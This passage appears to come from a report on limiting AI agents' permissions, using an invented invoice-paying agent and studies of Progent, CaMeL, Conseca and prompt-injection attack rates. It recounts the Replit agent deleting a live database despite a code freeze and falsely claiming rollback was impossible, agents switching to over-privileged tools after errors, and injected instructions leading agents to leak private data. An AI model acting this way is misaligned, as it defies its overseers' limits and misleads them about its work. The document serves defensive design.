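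In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of least privilege, that every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They wanted to limit the damage from accidents and errors, and to reduce the number of ways privileged programs can interact. Their statement does not specify how large a job is. The agent's job could be all of accounts payable, today's batch of invoices or a single payment, and these call for very different permissions.

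OWASP, a volunteer project that publishes guidance on software security, describes a weakness it calls "excessive agency" in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*. This weakness lets a language model's unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output cause damage, whatever made the model go wrong. OWASP traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. A tool has excessive functionality when it includes functions the job does not need, and excessive permissions when its login can do more in other systems than the job needs. Autonomy is excessive when high-impact actions go ahead without an independent check.

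OWASP's example, like Meta's, is an email assistant that an attacker's message tricks into forwarding private information. The assistant only needs to summarise mail, but its plug-in can also send messages. The developer could prevent this with a plug-in that only reads mail, a login that permits only reading, or a rule that the user must press "send" on every message.

Removing a permission is a more reliable way to limit an agent than removing a function. Suppose the payment agent's accounting plug-in can also edit supplier records. If the developer hides that function but leaves the login able to edit those records, any other tool that uses the login, such as a general database tool, can still edit them. If the company removes the permission instead, the function fails when the agent calls it. OWASP also warns about tools that developers try out and forget to disconnect, and about tools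 that serve one user but log in with an account that can open everybody's files.

Excessive agency rose from sixth to third in the new edition of OWASP's list of risks, published in August (OWASP, 2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, practitioners thought the threat had grown considerably, so the new rank at least partly reflects their concern.

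### Limits on tools, steps, arguments, results and delegation

The coarsest way to limit an agent is to restrict which tools it can use. The payment agent needs to look up orders and suppliers and create payments, but it does not need a web browser or a command line. OWASP advises developers to replace open-ended tools with ones that do a single thing, because an agent that uses a command line to save a file can also run any other command. A short list of single-purpose tools is still not enough, because an agent that can create payments without further limits could empty the company's account.

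The company can also make tools available only at certain steps. For example, the agent has no payment tool while it reads an invoice. An ordinary program adds the tool after the invoice has passed matching, and only for that invoice. Hidden text in the invoice then cannot trigger a payment during reading, but it can stay in the agent's context and affect what the agent pays at the payment step.

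Narrow permissions require limits on arguments, the values an agent passes to a tool, such as the payee and the amount. A company might allow its agent to pay only approved suppliers, up to $5,000 each time, once per invoice number, and only for today's batch. The list of approved suppliers stops a payment to a fraudster's new account, but not a payment to the wrong approved supplier. To stop that, the accounting system has to check the payee against the purchase order. The rule on invoice numbers stops an exact duplicate, but not a bill that a supplier has sent again under a new number.

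A limit on each payment also does little to limit the total. About 86 of the day's 95 invoices are for $5,000 or less. Suppose these usually total $55,000. An agent that paid $5,000 on each would send out 86 × $5,000 = $430,000 without exceeding the payment limit. A separate $60,000 limit on the batch would cut this worst case by about seven-eighths and rarely interfere with normal work. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) count limiting the combined effect of separate actions among the main unsolved problems in controlling agents.

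Tools can also return less data. The lookup tool can already leave most of a supplier's record out of the model's context. It could go further and return only "yes" or "no" when the agent asks whether the account number on an invoice matches the one on file, so the agent never sees the number on file. The company would need to limit how often this check can be run, since someone with enough tries could guess the account number.

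Finally, the company can limit what the agent passes on when it delegates. If the payment agent uses a second agent to read an invoice, the second agent needs access to that document but not to the ledger or the payment tool. Surapani and colleagues describe a well-designed system as one in which authority can only shrink as one agent delegates to another. But two agents with narrow permissions can still do together what neither could do alone. For example, one could read the ledger and pass its contents to another that can send email. The limits therefore have to apply to the whole group of agents as well as to each one.

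### Grants by role, by task and by action

These limits can take effect at different times, depending on what the company means by "the job".

| | Grant by role | Grant by task | Grant by single action |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When the decision happens** | When the company sets up the agent | When a task arrives | When the agent calls a tool |
| **Example for the payment agent** | Pay any approved supplier at any time | Pay the suppliers in today's batch until 5 p.m. | Pay this supplier $1,240 for this invoice |
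| **Main weakness** | Most permissions are unused most of the time | Someone or something has to predict what the task needs | Each action can look acceptable when the series is not |

Companies usually assign permissions by role because changing an employee's access for every task would take too much time. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) argues that this reason does not apply to agents. An agent's task arrives as text, so software can read it and work out which permissions to grant before the agent starts.

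Surapani and colleagues want permission decided at every tool call. An agent with a valid credential may still attempt something its user never delegated, and the supplier and the amount are often unknown until the call. The company can combine the three kinds of grant by using the role to set the widest possible access, narrowing it for each batch, and having the accounting system check every payment against the batch's limits.

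Any of these grants can be set to expire. If the agent needs two hours each working day to pay its batch, a credential that works only during those hours is live for 10 of the 168 hours in a week, and a stolen copy is useless the rest of the time. Expiry gives no protection during those two hours, when an agent following an injected instruction could pay out everything the other limits allow.

### An experiment with task grants

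Noyan tested how much granting permissions by task adds to granting them by role. The experiment used an invented company with six departments and a written policy. A language model generated 600 work requests, each labelled with the minimum permissions it needed from a set of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Independent expert labels agreed almost perfectly with these.

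In the test, an agent received a permission only if two checks both allowed it. The first was a role limit, a fixed list of permissions for each department. The second was a classifier, a small language model that read the request and predicted which permissions it needed. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100.

To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. Four permissions had the highest weight, eight the middle one and three the lowest, so an agent with all 15 had an exposure of

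4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

The score is the weight of the permissions withheld from the agent, divided by 31. Role limits alone withheld a weight of 8.65 on average, for a score of 27.9%. Adding the classifier raised the weight withheld to 26.15, for a score of 84.4%.

This large gap is measured against an agent that holds every permission for every task, which is worse than what many companies would set up. Compared with an agent that already has role limits, adding the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure. The score also counts permissions that the task needed, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. The classifier alone scored 84.2%. Adding role limits raised that by 0.2 points, but only because they blocked a permission the task required in two requests.

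The 84.4% score is also high largely because a typical request in this dataset needs only a few of the 15 permissions. After the classifier's decisions, an average weight of 4.89 remained, and only 0.53 of that was unnecessary. A perfect classifier would have had to grant at least the other 4.36, so it could have scored at most about 86%, only slightly more than Noyan's classifier.

The drawback was that many tasks could not finish. At the setting Noyan used to compare it with other models, the classifier denied at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks. Before the experiments, Noyan had decided that deployment would require a rate below 10% and a minimum precision (the share of granted permissions that were correct). No setting met both conditions. Because there were only 100 test tasks, the 21% figure is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 30%. The 84.4% score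 comes from a stricter setting, at which 23% of tasks lacked a permission they needed once the role limits were added.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that Noyan tested with six examples and no special training, denied a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks. But it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with 23% for the trained classifier. A company that chose Haiku over the classifier would have fewer blocked tasks but more exposure.

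Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading an uploaded file and sending a web request. The rules added nothing when the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden pair. When the experiment bypassed the classifier, the rules reduced exposure in three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 did not use both permissions in the forbidden pair and were blocked only because the department's role included both. Such a rule should therefore work better if it applies when an agent tries to use the second permission, which Noyan proposes but has not tested.

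Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of the unnecessary grants. It covered both harmless and sensitive data, so the classifier could not allow access to one without the other. Noyan concludes that dividing such permissions more finely would now help more than improving the classifier. The "create payment" permission has the same problem, and limiting its arguments is one way to divide it.

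The dataset is synthetic, so these results are limited evidence about a real office, where requests are often vague and change during the work. The same six departments appeared in training and testing, so the classifier may have learned their habits rather than how to read a policy. An attacker who can influence a task's description can make the classifier grant too much, but every request in the dataset was legitimate, so the experiment did not measure how often such an attack would succeed. The experiment shows that software can work out a grant for each task from the request alone, but the percentages could be very different elsewhere.

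The invented company may not need a classifier to predict permissions, because its agent does the same job 2,000 times a month. An employee can write the grant once and have a program fill in each day's suppliers and total. A classifier is more useful for a general assistant that receives a different request each time. If such an assistant handled 95 requests a day and 23% lacked a permission they needed, about 22 would stop or need someone's help.

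### Elastic least privilege

Denials would matter less if an agent could gain more access during a task and then lose it. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose such a system in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*. Their example is a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a service where programmers store code in separate projects called repositories. The user gives the assistant an older type of access token, a credential that covers every repository the user can reach. With it, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes.

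To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools. If it has other tools, an attacker who manipulates it can use those too. In a reported attack, a malicious instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents. A newer type of token, limited to reading the public repository, would have prevented this. But the user's next task might be to fix a failing build, which requires permission to change code, and the one after that might involve a different repository.

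Under elastic least privilege, an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions. Its owner sets an outer limit, and the agent can request any permission within that limit as a lease, which expires automatically. In one example, a lease lasts up to 60 minutes for reading and 20 for writing. Each lease draws on a budget that refills over time, at a base rate per minute of 1 unit for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The agent sees the rates in advance and can save budget by returning access early.

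The price rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of properties. The proposal takes its main combination from Meta's Rule of Two, so one session may not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and the power to change things or communicate externally. If φ is the share of these properties that the session has already acquired, the system multiplies the basic price by

1/(1 − φ).

With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. With all three, the formula would divide by zero, and the system refuses the request whatever budget is left. A property stays with the session after the lease ends, because the model's context still contains what the agent has read.

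Suppose the assistant has already read public issues, which are untrusted input. Reading the code then uses 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, which raises the multiplier to 3, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute. To fix the build, the assistant reads for six minutes, adds write access for another six, and then returns both permissions. This uses 93 units, including a small addition for making a second request. Taking both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would use 240.

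In the simulated attack, an instruction hidden in an issue makes the agent request private repositories one after another. It obtains eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. When it tries to publish what it has read, the system refuses because the session already combines untrusted input and sensitive data. The ban on this combination prevents the theft, while the budget only limits how much private code the agent can read and how long it has access. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the multiplier and visible prices provide no guarantee by themselves.

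Elastic least privilege is an untested proposal. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the model, and their short simulation is not an experiment. The guarantees would hold only if every action went through the system that issues the leases and every tool's properties were labelled correctly. If one tool kept a broad credential of its own, the system could not accurately track how much access the agent had.

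The system would not suit the accounts-payable agent well. The agent breaks the Rule of Two, so the system would block any payment in a session where the agent had already read an invoice and the ledger. The company would still have to split the work between sessions or arrange an exception. Charging by the minute also suits access to code better than access to money, since a wrong payment takes only a moment. Parkinson and colleagues say that actions nobody can undo should be forbidden or need separate approval each time.

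### Agents that choose the more powerful tool

The proposal cites *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which many agents used tools with higher privileges than they needed. The study used 544 simulated scenarios, each with a task and six tools, three with lower privileges and three with higher ones. Any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent had to change an employee's manager. It could use the normal personnel system, which checks and records the change, or write directly to the database and skip the checks.

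The researchers also made lower-privilege tools fail with temporary errors, such as a lost connection. An agent then had up to five turns in which it could retry the same tool, try another low-privilege tool, or move to a more powerful one. The researchers counted its choice as over-privileged if it used a powerful tool before trying all the adequate weaker ones.

Six of the 11 models made an over-privileged choice, picking a more powerful tool than the task needed, in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Models were more likely to make such choices after weaker tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in only 5 scenarios, but did so after trying one weaker tool in 13 and after trying two in 35. Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably reduce over-privileged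 choices. It made one model much less willing to carry out harmful tasks but increased its over-privileged choices from 50.4% to 60.7%.

In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same scenarios on eight models and found somewhat different rates. DeepSeek-v3.2's rate fell from 31.8% in the original study to 18.6%, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 55.9% to 12.9%, putting two of the original six models well below 30%. Differences in how the researchers ran the models may explain part of the change. The finding that models differ widely is more secure than the exact count of six models above 30%.

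The rerun also tested three small models with no tool failures. Qwen3-8B used a powerful tool in 8.1% of scenarios, whereas it made an over-privileged choice in 56.6% when tools failed. Qwen3-30B-A3B showed a similar gap, but the rate for Llama-3.1-8B did not change. The published percentages therefore describe agents under difficult conditions, and the problem could be much smaller with reliable tools.

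In another respect the original measure is too lenient, because it does not count an agent that tries each of the three weaker tools once and then uses a powerful one, even though any of the weaker tools would have worked on a second attempt. Kimi K2.5 made an over-privileged choice in 18.0% of scenarios by the original measure, but it used a powerful tool at some point in 87.3%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used one at some point in only 7.9%, but it completed just 19.9% of the tasks, mostly because it tried each weaker tool once, then stopped and reported the failure.

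The second study also tested one idea from the elastic proposal, that an agent might choose less powerful tools if it could see how powerful each one was. Parkinson and colleagues added a label to each tool showing its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. The labels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the use of powerful tools. Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer low privileges worked better. In the best result, the share of tasks that a model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. The test did not include budgets, leases or forbidden combinations, so elastic least privilege as a whole remains untested.

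Both studies let agents choose between adequate tools, but a company can often avoid giving them that choice. If the payment agent has only one payment function and the accounting system limits what that function can do, the agent has no more powerful tool to choose. Some jobs need both a limited tool and a more powerful one. An agent that maintains a database may usually need to change one record but occasionally have to repair a whole table. The company could give it temporary access to the more powerful tool for the repair.

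### Narrow grants against broad ones

The first argument for a broad grant is that it keeps work moving. As with data, it is hard to know in advance what an unfamiliar task will need, and each omission from a narrow grant causes a delay or another request for someone to check. Noyan's classifier shows that omissions can be common even when every task is short and clearly described.

Broad grants are also common because an unnecessary permission may cause no trouble for years, while a missing one stops someone's work the same day. In their elastic proposal, Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis, in which user and program accounts used only 1% of their permissions, and a study that found excessive permissions in 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub. These figures describe ordinary software and its users rather than AI agents in particular, but companies that add agents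 to such systems may give them excessive permissions too.

Narrowing one permission while leaving broader routes open may lead an agent to use those routes when a request is refused. For example, if the payment function refuses anything over $5,000 but a forgotten database tool can still write to the payments table, the agent may use the database tool instead. Models in both tool studies often turned to more powerful tools after an error. The studies simulated temporary faults rather than refusals, so agents may not respond to refusals in the same way, but the possibility is a reason to close the broader routes at the same time.

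Before widening an agent's permissions, the company can compare the time saved with the errors let through. Suppose raising the payment limit from $5,000 to $20,000 would spare the clerk 150 of her 200 monthly reviews. At four minutes each, that would save her 10 hours a month. If one draft in a hundred is wrong and she catches nine in ten errors, her reviews of those 150 invoices stop about 1.35 wrong payments a month, each between $5,000 and $20,000. The company might recover some of that money, but raising the limit would probably cost more than it saved unless other limits already stop most of these errors.

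Repeated requests can still show that a grant is too narrow. Parkinson and colleagues propose an automatic review when an agent keeps borrowing the same permission, but they leave the decision to the owner. Frequent use shows that the agent needs the access, but permanent access may still be unsafe.

The company can often reduce the number of approval requests without giving the agent much more freedom. Suppose 40 of the 200 large invoices are for rent, equipment leases and insurance, which cost the same every month. If the company granted permission that specifies the payee, exact amount and month for each, the agent could pay all 40 without asking, and the $5,000 limit would still apply to everything else.

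## Instructions to the agent and limits enforced outside it

The company could apply its $5,000 payment limit by writing "never pay more than $5,000" in the agent's instructions, having a second language model review each proposed payment, or setting the accounting system to refuse larger payments from the agent's credential. These would usually give the same result, but the first two depend on a language model making the right decision, while the accounting system refuses a $6,000 payment whatever led the agent to request it.

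### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code from instructions in ordinary language. He had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted the live database, according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin wrote in a post on 18 July, reproduced by SFist (2025), that the deletion happened "during a code freeze and shutdown". In screenshots he shared, the agent wrote that it had ignored an instruction to show him all proposed changes before making them.

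The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Vanlightly writes that Lemkin tried one anyway and got his data back, while *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a reposted Fast Company article, credits Replit with the recovery. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that also reversed database changes. Anyone who needs to know what an agent has done, or whether it can be undone, should therefore check the connected system rather than ask the agent.

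Most public information about the deletion comes from Lemkin and the agent's messages to him, although Nolan's *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (2025) also reports a response from Replit's chief executive. The agent's explanation that it had "panicked" is poor evidence of the cause, because a model generates such explanations in the same way as its other text. Whatever the cause, the freeze existed only as an instruction, and the agent still had permission to delete the database. If Replit had withdrawn that permission during the freeze, the deletion would have failed. Geeks Around Globe's *Replit AI Agent Deleted a Company’s Live Database* lists database separation among Replit's later fixes. Separating an agent's working database from the live one also enforces a limit outside the agent, provided the agent has no credential for the live one.

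### Why enforce limits outside the model

An instruction can fail because the model misreads it, loses it or follows someone else's instruction instead. The payment agent might apply "never pay more than $5,000" to each transfer and pay a $9,000 invoice in two parts. In a long session, software may shorten or drop older text, including the rule, to make room for new text. An invoice may also contain an injected instruction to ignore the limit. If the agent doesn't have permission to make a payment, the accounting system will refuse it in all these cases, because the permission check doesn't depend on the model.

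Christodorescu and colleagues compare training a model never to do something with a hardware feature that marks parts of a computer's memory as data the processor must never run as a program. The hardware feature works every time, so engineers can build other defences on it. Training only makes the forbidden behaviour unlikely, and how unlikely depends on the input. If a model refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can look for the other 1%.

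Prompt injection is more likely to succeed when attackers can try repeatedly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments. Attackers succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the figures would be about 38% for ten and 99% for a hundred, so some cases evidently resist attack better than others. Newer models may have lower rates, but an attacker who can send an invoice every week gets many attempts.

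A second model that checks the first can catch problems that nobody wrote a rule for, such as an invoice for garden furniture from a software supplier. If the agent follows 10% of injected instructions and the checker misses 10% of the resulting payments, only 1% of attacks would succeed, provided the two models fail independently. But an attacker can write text intended to fool both, and the checker has to read some of that text to do its job. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested three models built to detect injected instructions and found that they missed many attacks and raised many false alarms.

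Instructions are still useful because they shape what the agent attempts and can cover what permissions can't express, such as asking the clerk when two orders seem to fit the same invoice. An enforced limit can also be wrong. If someone types $50,000 instead of $5,000 into the accounting system, it will enforce the wrong limit just as reliably.

### One payment through a policy check

Security engineers call a program that enforces such limits a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues list its three classic requirements: every request must pass through it, attackers must be unable to alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. In the invented company, the monitor sits between the agent and the accounting system. It holds the payment credential, which the agent never sees. A payment then goes through these steps:

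1. The agent reads an invoice and requests a payment of $1,240 to supplier 417 for invoice 8823.
2. The monitor identifies the agent and its current batch, and loads the rules that apply. If no rule allows the request, the monitor refuses it.
3. It checks the company's records to confirm that the supplier is approved, the amount matches a purchase order and nobody has already paid the invoice.
4. It checks that the amount is no more than $5,000, that the payment would not take the day's total above $60,000, and that it is before 5 p.m.
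5. If every check passes, the monitor reserves $1,240 of the day's total, so that a simultaneous request cannot use the same money. It then sends the payment with its own credential.
6. It logs the request and the decision. After a refusal, it tells the agent the reason, and the agent can correct the request or pass the invoice to the clerk.

The monitor never interprets the wording of the invoice, so hidden text has no way to persuade it.

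If the company ran this check only when the agent started work at nine, it could confirm only that the agent is allowed to make payments in general. By three in the afternoon, someone may have suspended the supplier, or the clerk may have paid the invoice by hand. The day's total may have reached $59,300, so another $1,240 would exceed the limit. The agent may also have read a malicious invoice. Checking every access when it happens is an old security principle called complete mediation, which Surapani and colleagues apply to each tool call.

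### Progent, Conseca and CaMeL

Handwritten rules suit the payment agent's repetitive work but not a general assistant's varied requests. Progent, Conseca and CaMeL, three systems from 2025, have a language model write rules or a plan for each request and leave enforcement to an ordinary program.

In Progent, a policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool with particular arguments. Progent applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the initial policy from the user's request, before the agent reads anything an attacker could influence.

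In Shi and colleagues' example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The initial policy only lets the agent search for that email. The list includes posting a summary of the user's recent mail on Slack, so the model proposes allowing the agent to read mail and post messages. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model limits posts to that name. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker, and the model might be fooled into proposing a rule that allows this.

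Progent compares each proposed policy with the current one. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that the old policy already allowed every call the new one allows. A solver, a program that can prove whether any values meet a set of logical conditions, searches for a call that only the new policy would allow. If one exists, the change needs approval from a person or from a rule set in advance. An attacker who fools the model therefore still cannot widen the agent's permissions silently. In one set of tests, only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval.

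*Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) proposes Conseca, a system that keeps untrusted text from the model that writes the policy. The model receives the user's request and information the developer has decided to trust, such as email addresses and folder names, but not the contents of emails. For a request to answer urgent work emails, the policy might let the agent send mail only from the user's account, to work addresses and with "urgent" in the subject line, and forbid it to delete anything. Each rule comes with a reason that a person can check. But if the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the model lacks the information to determine which actions those tasks require. Progent can add permissions after the agent has read the email, which is why it needs an approval step.

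CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues, also controls where data can go. A planning model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. To extract something from untrusted text, the program sends the text to a separate model that cannot use tools. Special software runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may read it, and checks both before every tool call.

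For the accounts-payable agent, the program might extract the invoice number and amount, find the matching order and pay the account in the supplier file. An instruction hidden in the invoice cannot add a web search, because the program has no such step. The company could also set CaMeL to block any payment to an account number that came from an invoice.

Fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted data does not by itself protect the data that passes between steps. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) gives the example of an agent that plans to summarise a web report and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website cannot add a step to the plan, but can put a fraudulent message in the report, and the agent may include it in the email.

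### Attack tests and completed tasks

Most of the published tests use AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which some of the data contains planted instructions. ASB is a similar benchmark with ten kinds of agent. Attack success is the share of attacks in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the Progent test with a small open model. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on new variants of 40 AgentDojo office cases.

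| Test | Attack success without the system | Attack success with it | Effect on legitimate tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% | 1.0% | Little change |
| Progent on ASB (Shi and colleagues) | 70.3% | 3.9% | Little change |
| Progent on AgentDojo, small model (Narisetty and colleagues) | 25.8% | 4.2% | Large loss |
| CaMeL on AgentDojo (original result, cited by Narisetty and colleagues) | Not given | None of the kinds it is meant to stop | 77% completed, against 84% without it |
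| CaMeL on new variants (Chang and colleagues) | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% completed with it |
| Conseca on 20 office tasks (Tsai and Bagdasarian) | Not measured | Not measured | 60% completed, against 70% without it |

Shi and colleagues measured Progent's headline results with every proposed expansion approved automatically, to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% therefore mainly reflects how well the model's rules fitted the tasks, not the approval step. The initial policy alone reduced attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. No attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed a security-conscious reviewer, and a busy clerk might approve more.

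*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that malicious tool results could lead Progent to relax its own restrictions. The solver in the current version of Progent would detect such a change, but a user who approves everything would still allow it.

The re-run is more worrying for a company that needs its agent to finish its work. Shi and colleagues found that Progent barely reduced the number of completed tasks, but Narisetty and colleagues found a large drop in their re-run. Narisetty and colleagues' agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a much weaker model, which may have been worse at recovering from refusals. A company would have to test its own agent to find out which result applies.

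Narisetty and colleagues' main concern is that researchers have mostly tested these systems against fixed sets of attacks. Most of the 12 defences in the study Willison summarised had also looked strong on such tests until attackers adapted to them. In the re-run, a handwritten attack designed to target Progent succeeded in only 2.6% of cases, no more often than the standard attacks. Shi and colleagues tried three adaptive attacks, which raised the success rate only slightly. These results are encouraging, but they cover one system and a few attack methods. Persuasive text cannot override a rule that blocks all outgoing email, so a determined attacker would probably target the model that writes the rules, the person who approves changes, or the actions the rules allow.

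For CaMeL, the gap between 77% and 27.5% of tasks completed is hard to interpret. With 40 cases, 27.5% means 11 completed tasks, and the 2.5% attack success rate is a single case. The results also depend heavily on the setup. CaMeL's planning model writes its program before seeing any results, so it needs a description of the form each tool's results will take. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that AgentDojo's standard tool descriptions leave this out, and that CaMeL needed it to complete a reasonable share of tasks. Adding it takes modest work, once for each set of tools. CaMeL also costs more to run, since it processes almost three times as much text.

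Planning ahead is harder when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the plan has to allow for whatever might appear there. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 calls and 4 branches on AgentDojo.

Conseca has the least evidence behind it. Tsai and Bagdasarian planted one email asking the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities to an employee. The unrestricted agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails. With Conseca, the agent could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. Conseca reduced task completion about as much as a fixed policy that allowed everything except deletion, under which the agent completed 61% of tasks. Both policies sometimes blocked small steps that the tasks did not strictly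 require, and the simple agent could not find another way to do the tasks.

### Isolated environments and network limits

A policy check only controls requests that pass through it. An agent that can run its own code may be able to read a password from a file and contact the bank directly. To prevent this, a developer can run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses the code inside it can reach. The only company files in the payment agent's sandbox could be the day's invoices. Its network rules could allow connections only to the model provider and the policy monitor.

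A sandbox containing a copy of the database and no credential for the original would have limited the damage in the Replit case. If the agent had deleted the copy, Lemkin could have made another. A sandbox helps less with making payments, the agent's main job, because a payment has to leave the sandbox to take effect. The monitor must still control which payments go out.

An agent with restricted network access can still leak data through the addresses it is allowed to contact. If it is allowed to download invoices from a file-sharing site, it may also be able to upload the supplier file there. In EchoLeak, Microsoft's list of approved sites for loading images did not stop the researchers' attack. Isolation can also fail outright, and in 2026 some agents reached external systems that no one had authorised them to enter.

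Agents that use a browser are also difficult to restrict with rules about clicks and keystrokes, because the same click can open a page or approve a payment. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that applies its rules to the messages the browser sends to websites. Those messages show what a click will do, such as posting a comment on a particular page. Website developers must supply information about what the messages mean, and predicting the right rules from a user's request remains an open research problem.

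### Misuse of permitted actions

The strongest objection to these limits is that an agent can do harm with actions it is allowed to take. A company that needs its agent to pay suppliers has to give it permission to do so, and every wrong payment within the limits uses that same permission. Fixed rules can check names, amounts and dates, but not whether the agent is paying an invoice because the goods arrived or because of a hidden instruction to pay early. As a company removes permissions it doesn't need, a larger share of the remaining harm will come from those it has to keep.

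Research on the three systems supports this. Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and they left two such attacks out of their tests, both of which tried to steer an AI travel agent towards a different but legitimate hotel. Chang and colleagues give the example of a document that says to send a completed report to a certain address. An agent that sends the report has been manipulated if the user asked for a summary, but is doing its job if the user asked it to follow the document's instructions. The tool call could be identical, so a rule based only on the call cannot distinguish the two cases.

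Permitted actions can also combine across agents. In *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, Parisel (2026) proposes mapping which agents can communicate directly or write to something that another agent reads. For example, the map would connect an agent that sorts incoming mail to a payment agent if the first can write notes in a folder that the second consults and their combined permissions pass a threshold that the company sets. The map can show where to add a check, but a connection is only a possible route to harm, and the method does not show whether anyone has used it.

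Limits on arguments answer part of the objection. If the monitor requires a matching order and a delivery record, the company can block payments for goods that never arrived without knowing the agent's intentions. But those records may be missing or false. A consultant's invoice for "advice in March" has no delivery record, and a dishonest warehouse employee can enter a delivery that never happened.

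Caps on value and frequency limit the loss when the other checks fail. With a daily cap of $60,000 and ordinary payments of $55,000, an attacker who took $5,000 a day would never trigger the cap. Over 21 working days, the company would lose $105,000. A lower cap would reduce that loss but block legitimate payments on busy days. A limit on the number of payments to each supplier would stop a sudden burst of payments, but not a fraudster who sends one false invoice a month.

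Policies that a model writes for each task reflect the user's intent more closely, because they start from the user's request. Conseca blocked forwarding when the user wanted emails sorted and allowed it when the user wanted urgent requests carried out. In the second case, a malicious request inside an urgent email would still get through. The user's request also has to be specific. "Pay today's invoices" authorises every invoice in the batch, including a false one, and a model cannot infer a distinction the user never made. In Shi and colleagues' ASB tests, most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate tools, and the researchers thought people would also struggle to tell them apart.

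Monitoring can detect patterns that no single request reveals. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that sending one email is harmless but flooding an inbox is not, and that Conseca would miss the difference because it checks each action separately. A program that monitors the payment agent could flag a supplier whose invoices have doubled since the spring, or a run of payments just under $5,000. It will miss fraud that looks like ordinary business, and a low alert threshold will produce more alerts than anyone can investigate. An approval gate would send some of these payments to a person for review, but only as many as that person has time to judge.

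An alert also does little good once the money has gone. The company could have the accounting system hold each approved payment until the next morning, giving the monitoring program and anyone responding to its alerts several hours to stop it. The delay would hardly matter for an invoice due in 30 days.

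## Whose authority the agent acts on

An accounting system applies the limits of whichever account is logged in. If the payment agent logs in as the clerk, it gets the clerk's limits. If it uses a general finance account, it gets that account's limits, even when a trainee with no payment rights started the task. The company therefore has to choose whose permissions the agent uses as well as how narrow they are. The choice of account also affects whose name appears in the log after a mistake and what the company must switch off to stop the agent.

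### A borrowed login, a shared account or a separate identity

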